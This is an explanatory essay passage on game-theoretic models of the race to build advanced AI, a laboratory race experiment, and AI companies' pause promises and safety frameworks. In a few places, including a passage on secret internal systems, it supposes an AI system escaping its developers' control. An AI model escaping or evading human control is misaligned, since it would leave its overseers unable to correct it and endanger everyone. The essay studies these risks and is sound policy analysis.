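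A more recent model supports the worry about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, they spend a larger share on speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI arrives. Above a critical number, firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. The paper also finds that consolidation into fewer firms can help in some circumstances.

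### How bad would a disaster have to be?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory when enmity is at its highest. Most people would say that human extinction is much worse than coming second, and later authors have built models that allow for this.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gives the simplest model. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, and D the size of the loss if the winner loses control. Breaking a joint pause is a bad bet when the chance of losing control is above W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if D equals W, 10% if D is nine times W, and 1% if D is 99 times W. The commentator Hunter Ash's earlier claim that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%" is right only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good.

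The formula does not include the harm of losing to a rival, because a developer that keeps to the pause does not lose if its rival keeps to it too. Fear of losing explains why a developer would race if its rival races, and it also makes trust harder. In the second row of the first table, if the lone pauser got 0 instead of 10, Alder would need to be 60% sure that Birch would pause, rather than 52%.

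Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes, argued in 2024 that any arms-control equilibrium around superintelligence would be unstable because breaking out would be too easy and too tempting. His claim concerns the size of W and the chance of getting away with a breakout, and no formula can refute it. A commenter on the post raised the related difficulty that individuals make the decisions, and one who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning about as much as life itself. For that person, W and D are close, so the threshold is back near 50%.

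Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar dividing line for two countries. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. When c is greater, they call the game a coordination game, which here has the same structure as an assurance game. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, which is worth 16. A joint slowdown is then stable if c is above 16.

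In both models the danger is no greater with two racers than with one, so holding back once the rival has started does not reduce it. That rules out the third row of the first table, except where doom is certain. The case for a country pausing whatever China does therefore depends on showing that a second racer adds a lot of danger, for instance by leaving the first no time for tests.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), whose argument resembles that of Rendall and colleagues, also describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma.

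### The case for a self-interested moratorium

Roussel and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a model where two states, one of them possibly ahead, each choose to race or pause. They set the chance of losing control at 15% if the winner raced, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, and at zero if it paused. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose AI is safe is worth 1 − W, where W is now the winner's advantage and equals 1 if the winner takes all. If control is lost, both states lose C, which can be more than 1. Technological uncertainty is measured by σ, and when it is large, a small advantage matters less.

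The formulas from Roussel and colleagues give the values of C at which states' choices change. Take two equally capable states with a winner's advantage (W) of 1 and σ = 0.1, where a state that races alone wins 82% of the time. If C is below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if the other does, which they call the Trust world. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Lowering W to 0.7 while keeping σ at 0.1 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

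A clear lead produces a fourth world, Subversion. Suppose σ is 0.1, the winner takes all and the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The leader would gain little by racing, but the laggard is unlikely to win otherwise. This comes closest to the American fear that China would use a pause to overtake the United States. When C is above about 3.6, the laggard pauses too.

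A C of 1.6 is a low threshold if losing control could mean extinction. On these numbers, two governments that believed in a 15% risk and took extinction seriously would mainly struggle to trust each other. But in the formulas, a state that pauses can still win, and it then gets superintelligence with no risk. That is closer to careful development than to a moratorium, and it makes pausing look better than it would if safety research might fail or if the pause had no end. The formulas also assume that somebody always wins, so σ captures the role of luck in the contest but not the possibility that nobody can build superintelligence.

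Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications: there are only two states, each chooses once, with no middle course, and both agree about C. They expect that more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain. They also note that leaders facing elections may not choose what is best for their country in the long run.

They concede that the room for a moratorium looks limited today but argue that it is growing, because people increasingly see loss of control as damaging. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. (Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter.) The evidence of public concern is good, but much of it is about how likely a disaster is,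 which the model fixes at 15%, and little of it is about China. American leaders also haven't moved steadily in one direction, as the remarks by Hegseth and Trump show.

### How people behaved in a laboratory race

These models are not evidence of how anyone behaves. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play companies in a technological race. They analysed 2,888 choices made after the first round by 338 participants, about 44% of whom were South African.

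In each round, two anonymous players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

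Only players who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. A little cheating was very attractive under these rules, because one Unsafe choice in a nine-round game was enough to beat a rival who always chose Safe, and it carried a setback risk of 1%, 7% or 10%.

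Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The gap between the low-risk group and the others was modest, about a third of a standard deviation. One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the averages do not support it. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but participants did not. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk also did not predict who chose Unsafe.

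The rival's last move mattered more. In the simpler analyses, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. The effect was weaker in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds by about a third when the player's own last move had been Safe, and the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

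To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four types of player. Some always choose Safe and some always choose Unsafe. The other two types copy the rival's last move, but one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe. If two copiers open with the same move, they both repeat it to the end. The model reproduces the broad pattern across the risk groups, though it fits best with a lot of random behaviour added.

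The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, but this effect is barely significant (p = 0.048) and stops being significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, with those ahead somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

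Theory suggests the effect of falling behind should vary too. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

AI companies differ from these players in ways that could push the result in either direction. They have billions of dollars at stake instead of a few pounds, they can talk to each other and hire lawyers, and they answer to regulators. The most important difference is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the disasters that worry supporters of a pause would hurt everyone. The experiment also had no group that developed the technology without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

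## When would rivals slow down out of self-interest?

A developer that must choose permanently between pausing and racing cannot respond if its rival cheats. Real companies can slow down in March, look at what their competitors have released, and speed up again in June. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two such companies, caring only about profit, would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. They find that the outcome depends on how dangerous racing is compared with the growth a company gives up by slowing. Over a middle range of danger, it also depends on what each company expects the other to do.

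### Two firms and a safety threshold

The two firms are again Alder and Birch. At every moment each picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1 that the firms cannot change. A firm is pacing when its capability is at the threshold and it moves at speed g, so that safety keeps up with it.

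There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, both face a *hazard*, or rate of risk, of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. At a hazard of 0.9, for example, the chance of disaster within one unit of time is 59%. The hazard can jump when the leader crosses the threshold and can keep rising as the leader gets further above it. A firm that trails a racing rival doesn't add to the danger, so it can't reduce the danger by slowing down.

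Before any disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i is its capability and A_j is its rival's. The number α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how much the rival's progress lowers it. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that gains 0.1 in capability while its rival stands still earns 22% more, and the rival earns 10% less. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is greater than β, so both firms gain when they advance by the same amount. Each firm discounts the future at rate r, which is higher for a more impatient firm.

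They then compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A firm that follows the racing strategy always moves at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it draws level. A firm that is ahead chooses the most profitable moment, if there is one, to slow down and let its rival catch up. Two firms that are level race below the threshold, pace at it, pause a little above it, and race again far above it.

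The hazard may change as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard.

### Three levels of danger

If two level firms on the threshold pace together, their profits grow at g(α − β), and each unit of current profit is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If they race together, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms face the effective hazard λ, so each unit is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). Racing together is worth more when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the growth they give up by pacing together. In that case, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium, because either firm can secure at least the value of a joint race by racing, however its rival responds.

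The second cutoff is (1 − g)α. A leader whose rival always races can slow to the speed of safety for a while, which reduces its own profit growth by (1 − g)α. The rival's progress hurts it equally whether or not the leader slows, so β does not affect the comparison. If the effective hazard is above this cutoff, the leader gains by spending a short time on the threshold, even though its rival narrows the gap. Universal racing is then no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

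Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. This middle range has width (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. If β were zero, the level of danger alone would determine whether firms race or pace.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The cutoffs are therefore 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Joint pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and joint racing is worth 1/2.9, or 0.3448, so both firms prefer to pace together. But if each expects the other to race, both race.

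To see how much depends on being able to respond, suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 and each firm has to fix its speed forever at the start. Their profit formula then gives these payoffs for Alder:

| | Birch paces forever | Birch races forever |
|---|---|---|
| Alder paces forever | 0.400 | 0.256 |
| Alder races forever | 0.417 | 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms would end up with 0.345. But Alder gets 0.417 only if Birch keeps pacing while Alder pulls away, and Birch has no reason to do that if it can see what Alder is doing.

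### One slowdown with two possible results

Now suppose that Alder is on the threshold with a lead of 0.10 and slows to 0.5 while Birch races. Birch catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, Alder's profit stays flat because Birch's progress cancels the growth from Alder's own progress, and this period is worth 0.150 to Alder. Profits after that are discounted by 45%. If Birch keeps racing and Alder joins it, Alder's later profits are worth 0.189 after the discount, for a total of 0.3396. If Birch paces once it has caught up, they are worth 0.220, for a total of 0.370.

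Alder would have got 0.3448 by racing from the start. So slowing down is a mistake if Birch will always race but a good decision if Birch will reciprocate, and Alder has to choose before it knows which Birch will do.

On these figures, Alder does better by slowing down if it thinks Birch is at least 17% likely to reciprocate. The required confidence rises quickly with the size of the lead, reaching 48% for a lead of 0.20, because Alder has to wait longer for Birch to catch up. With a lead above about 0.29, Alder does better by racing than by slowing down at once, even if Alder is certain that Birch would pace.

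That seems to favour cooperation between close competitors, but Roussel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that two states are most tempted to speed up when neither is far ahead. In their model a clear leader can pause and still expect to win, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms compete indefinitely, and a leader gives up profit every day it waits. Which model fits better depends on whether competition in AI has an end point at which someone wins.

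Neither model explains how a firm comes to expect restraint from its rival. In Fernández Domingos and Han's online experiment, participants who opened with an Unsafe move were more likely to choose Unsafe later, so early conduct may influence what follows. Their theoretical model has a pattern like Fudenberg and Koh's. When strategies with higher payoffs are much more likely to spread, players who always choose Unsafe prevail at a maximum risk of 10%, those who open with Unsafe and then copy their rival prevail at 60%, and those who open with Safe and then copy prevail at 90%. The experiment's participants behaved much more erratically than the model's players.

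### The threat to start racing again

Under the pacing strategy, if one firm breaks away, its rival races to catch up, so the lead may not last. Fudenberg and Koh also examine a harsher threat, a permanent return to racing, known as a *grim trigger*. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a firm that will always race. But carrying it out hurts both firms, lowering each one's value from 0.40 to 0.345.

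Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a similar threat to two countries in a pause. Each values mutual restraint at 2.5, a secret advance that goes unanswered at 3.2, an open race at 1.0, and waiting while the other country advances at 0.6. A country that discovers cheating in time will restart its own programme, because 1.0 is better than 0.6. Cheating is therefore a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0, which is no better on average than a certain 2.5 once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%. Gan chose these values for illustration, but they show that a threat can deter cheating even when detection is far from certain. At 32%, however, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds about two times in three.

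Cooperation between profit-seeking firms is not necessarily safe either. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in some cases where the firms discount future profits only lightly and the hazard is constant, both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. A regulator that saw one firm hold back while the other advanced might mistake the turn-taking for restraint.

### How long can cheating stay hidden?

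Companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough late. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. Suppose both firms have been pacing, and Alder secretly starts to race. Birch keeps pacing until it finds out L units of time later, then races forever. Both now move at the same speed, so Alder keeps a lead of L(1 − g).

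B(L) is the value of this plan to Alder, measured from when its faster models reach the market. Suppose the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β) and the actual hazard always stays below (1 − g)α. Then joint pacing is an equilibrium as long as B(L) is no greater than P(0), the value of pacing together from the threshold. The longest tolerable lag is the one at which B(L) = P(0).

With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the same parameters as before, P(0) is 0.40. Until Birch reacts, Alder's profit grows at 1.5 (α minus β times g), while discounting and the hazard together reduce its value at 3.9, a net decline of 2.4. After Birch reacts, profit grows at only 1, so the net decline is 2.9. Adding the two periods gives:

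B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9 = 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L)

With no lag, this is 0.3448, the value of a joint race. As the lag grows, it approaches 0.4167, the value of racing against a firm that never reacts. Setting it equal to 0.40 gives e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, so L is about 0.61.

A slightly different hazard changes the answer a lot:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
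|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 1 or more, the danger alone is enough to deter a firm from cheating by racing past the threshold, even if nobody would ever find out.

Fudenberg and Koh did not convert their model's unit of time into months, and there is no obvious way to do it. If a firm discounts future profit at 10% a year, then r = 3 makes one unit thirty years, and the tolerable lag is about eighteen years. But α = 2 means that a firm's own progress can multiply its profit by about seven in one unit. If that takes a year, one unit is a year and the tolerable lag is about seven months. The model shows that a maximum lag exists and what makes it longer or shorter, but it does not provide a deadline for inspectors.

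A real lag might also hide more than the lag in this model, which assumes that an internal AI system earns no profit and creates no danger until its maker deploys it. A company that used a secret system to speed up research would gain immediately, and if the system escaped control inside the laboratory, the disaster could come before any rival knew the system existed. Both possibilities strengthen Fudenberg and Koh's case for revealing internal progress early, for instance through an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside the company.

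### When does information about a rival help?

This case for openness seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowing rivals' capabilities can make disaster more likely. But the teams in their model choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can speed up when they learn that a rival has, and each holds back because it knows the others can respond this way. News that two firms are nearly level could therefore encourage them to cut corners just before a decisive product launch, but help sustain restraint when the competition has years to run.

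Faster detection can still do harm in a continuing competition. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they have stopped, and each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. The paper quotes an exchange at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor did too. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard.

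Such firms can coordinate by stopping at the same moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other notices and follows. Fast detection helps the firm that stops first. But it also means that a firm due to stop on an agreed date loses little by racing on briefly until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. If both firms reason this way, neither stops.

In one example, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore leave distrustful rivals worse off, although a large one would help them. An 8% chance is enough for a joint stop in this example because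 an agreed stop is worth more than eight times as much as endless racing. Companies that expected less from a stop would need more trust.

Whether firms can restart explains most of the difference from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. A firm that can speed up again loses only a little by slowing first, as Alder did. If stopping means dismissing the research staff and selling the chips, a firm has much more reason to wait for proof. This favors pauses that companies can reverse, although such pauses are also easier to abandon.

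### The danger that remains during a pause

In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger disappears once both firms stop, because it comes only from developing more capable models. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* instead assumes that a model above the safety threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up, whether or not anyone is building another one. Gan includes both a risk for every month that people use a model of a given capability and a separate risk from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes the risk from training, but the risk from use continues.

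This limits when firms would agree to wait. Suppose Alder and Birch are level, somewhat above the threshold, and face a constant hazard of 0.9. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, a joint pause is worth more than a race only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time, during which the chance of disaster is 11%. If the wait is longer, both firms race, even under the pacing strategy, because pausing would still expose them to much of the risk while their profits stopped growing. A constant hazard is the least favourable case for pausing, and firms would accept a longer wait if the danger fell during it. Even so, postponing a pause until the danger is obvious may leave the firms too far above the threshold to want one.

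Faster safety research (a higher g) shortens the wait and also reduces what a firm gives up by pacing. At a constant hazard of 0.9, racing is the only equilibrium when g is below 0.1, both racing and pacing are equilibria between 0.1 and 0.55, and pacing is the only one above 0.55. Faster safety research helps less if the danger starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Universal racing can then remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1, because a racing firm pulls ahead of safety so slowly that it runs little risk.

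If the danger grows as a race goes on, patience helps because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part. If the hazard is constant, patience does not move the two cutoffs, but it still lengthens the tolerable lag because a patient firm cares less about the quick profit from cheating. In the example, the tolerable lag rises from 0.61 to 0.98 if r falls from 3 to 2.

In the baseline scenario of Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if two countries race at full speed, 27% if both pause for 12 calendar months while continuing safety research, and 7% if they pause for 24. All three figures assume that the first country to build AI better than the best human experts thereby ends the danger from the other's programme. If the second programme instead runs to completion, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%, so almost all the benefit of the longer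 pause depends on what happens to the second programme after the pause ends.

A pause also becomes harder to keep the longer it lasts. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. A follower that starts cheating at the beginning would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability, but only 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 if it waits two years. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, that monitoring becomes too expensive for a voluntary agreement after about 19 months. If both countries commit to the same safety research and can check that the other does it, the agreement can last about 25 months.

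### How well do the assumptions fit?

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models two firms. Restraint would be harder with more, because the danger depends on the most capable AI model and a single firm that keeps racing can put all the others at risk. The University of Chicago article *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which firms can race even at an expected loss. They would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so, as co-author Wioletta Dziuda puts it, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." But if one firm can credibly commit to caution, its competitors in the model should slow down too.

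Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a disaster ruins both firms, while falling behind only reduces profit. Their result may not hold if losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes almost everything, and finds that the size of the shared catastrophe then has no effect on the decision to race. A player that is certain it will be ruined if it falls behind would rather lead, even if leading gives it only a slim chance of survival. This problem matters more between states than between companies. OpenAI could tolerate a year in second place, as companies in its position have done, but a government that expected a rival's AI to disable its nuclear deterrent would find second place much harder to accept. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh count only the profits that firms would lose in a disaster. Firms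 that also cared about everyone else's losses would be more willing to slow down.

The model assumes that both firms know the true hazard. If Birch believed the hazard was only 0.4, it would prefer a joint race (which it would value at 0.417) to joint pacing (0.40), so Alder could not deter it from racing by threatening to race too.

Safety progress probably also depends on what the firms do. Companies pay for much of the research, and better models can help with it. In Gan's model, a developer that quadruples the share of its computing power devoted to safety learns 1.5 times as fast. Competition could reduce that share, but a pause that cut a company's income could reduce its safety budget too. If nobody did safety research during a pause, it would have no natural end, because g in Fudenberg and Koh's model would be close to zero and firms above the threshold would be waiting for progress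 that had nearly stopped.

Finally, the firms in the model have no investors, debts or research costs, and adding these would have mixed effects. A real company that could avoid part of its computing bill by slowing down would have another reason to do so. In Gan's example, lower development costs account for 40% of what each country gains from cooperating. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on the biggest and most capable models may not be the best sales pitch anyway. But a company with commitments like Anthropic's has already signed the contracts, so it saves little by pausing and has to be impatient, whatever its managers think about the long run. Raising r from 3 to 5 in the example cuts the longest tolerable lag from 0.61 to 0.35, so an indebted rival would need closer monitoring.

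## What became of companies' promises to pause?

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk. No leading developer paused and no government imposed a moratorium. In July, before the six months were over, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

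The letter specified when the pause should start and how long it should last, but it named no event that would give a company a reason to stop if it thought its next model was safe. Later that year, companies began making promises that depended on what their models could do.

### Pausing as an if-then promise

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards and when the company will hold back. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed within a few months, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

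Under such a policy, the company tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping people with little training to make a biological weapon. If the model has such an ability, the company must not go further until it has put stricter safeguards against misuse and theft in place. The company therefore has to pause only if its safety work falls behind.

Anthropic described the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund also read the old policy as a commitment to pause. But Anthropic had described only the first sets of safeguards in detail. It left the safeguards for much more capable models, the ones that worried people most, largely undefined until it knew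 more.

Anthropic kept its main promise when it first came due. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, although its tests had not settled whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. It was less strict about details. Anthropic (2026) records on its policy page that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Also in May 2025, Anthropic amended the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and very little from theft by a few employees. That may well be right, but a promise does little to constrain a company that can edit a requirement in the month it has to meet it.

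### Clauses about less careful rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three areas of capability, including biology and chemistry. When OpenAI announced this version, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

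The check on overall risk is weaker than it looks. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model adds little danger, because anyone who wants that help can get it from the first. OpenAI could therefore pass its own check just when it most wanted to relax its safeguards. The last condition is stronger because it requires OpenAI to keep better safeguards than the rival. Even so, the least careful developer sets the minimum for every company that adopts a clause like this.

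Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the framework bars broad deployment of a model until an internal body has approved a documented case that the model is safe. ConductAtlas also reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them. That explains why a company might want to tie its precautions to its rivals', but it does not go as far as reserving a right to relax them.

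### Anthropic withdraws the unilateral promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version, which has two lists of precautions. The first lists precautions Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. The second lists precautions it thinks the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under the previous version, Anthropic would not train or deploy a model if the safeguards were not ready. Now it promises to delay only in situations defined partly by what competitors are doing.

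Anthropic added some duties in return. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, and it grades itself against them. It describes the goals as public targets, not hard commitments.

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Second, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth and had done little about safety. Third, one company alone might be unable to build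 some of the safeguards for more capable models. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet.

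Of these reasons, the impossibility of the safeguards matters most for a pause. Ambiguous tests had not stopped Anthropic from putting ASL-3 in place. But a company that promises to wait for safeguards nobody can build has promised to stop indefinitely, and that is when an if-then promise would have made the most difference. Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it openly withdrew the promise before it came due, which might have been soon. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

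Critics disagreed about how much credit the openness deserved. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thought breaking them officially was more honest than breaking them silently. In March, Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* treated the revision as part of a wider retreat under competitive pressure. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that all the laboratories "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case only because it had talked most about safety. He also blamed the companies for the incentives, arguing that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Anthropic can reply that its framework helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. But by Anthropic's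 own description, those laws require developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and so fall well short of requiring anyone to stop.

### The policy now in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its promises about delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress in a way that looks likely to accelerate further.

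| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue this about its own | To delay as needed until its precautions match theirs |
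| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Anything else | No delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |

The last row covers a close race against even one careless competitor, the case that people who worry about races mostly have in mind. It probably also describes the industry today. The leading American companies are at most a few months apart, so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody else was close. The second row applies only if every competitor is careful and Anthropic can tell.

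Anthropic has replaced its unilateral promise to pause with a conditional one, so it and a like-minded rival could both keep racing while each waits for evidence about the other. An amendment in April stated that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but rivals cannot rely on that as they could on a promise to pause.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic already has a highly capable model. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI itself explained much of the increase. This closely resembles the second half of the definition, but Anthropic's test concerns aggregate capabilities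 and uses an earlier baseline, from before AI contributed much to research. Under the July amendment, the threshold is also not crossed if AI is merely preventing a slowdown.

### What companies have held back

A promise that a company can rewrite is weak evidence of what it will do, so it is also important to look at what companies have done. In July 2025, Sam Altman postponed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model for more safety tests, on the grounds that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. The delay did OpenAI little harm because its main business did not depend on this model.

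Anthropic gave up more early in 2026, when it refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios reports that the department cut its use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses. Anthropic lost a government customer but gained some public support, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart. The dispute did not slow Anthropic's training or release of models.

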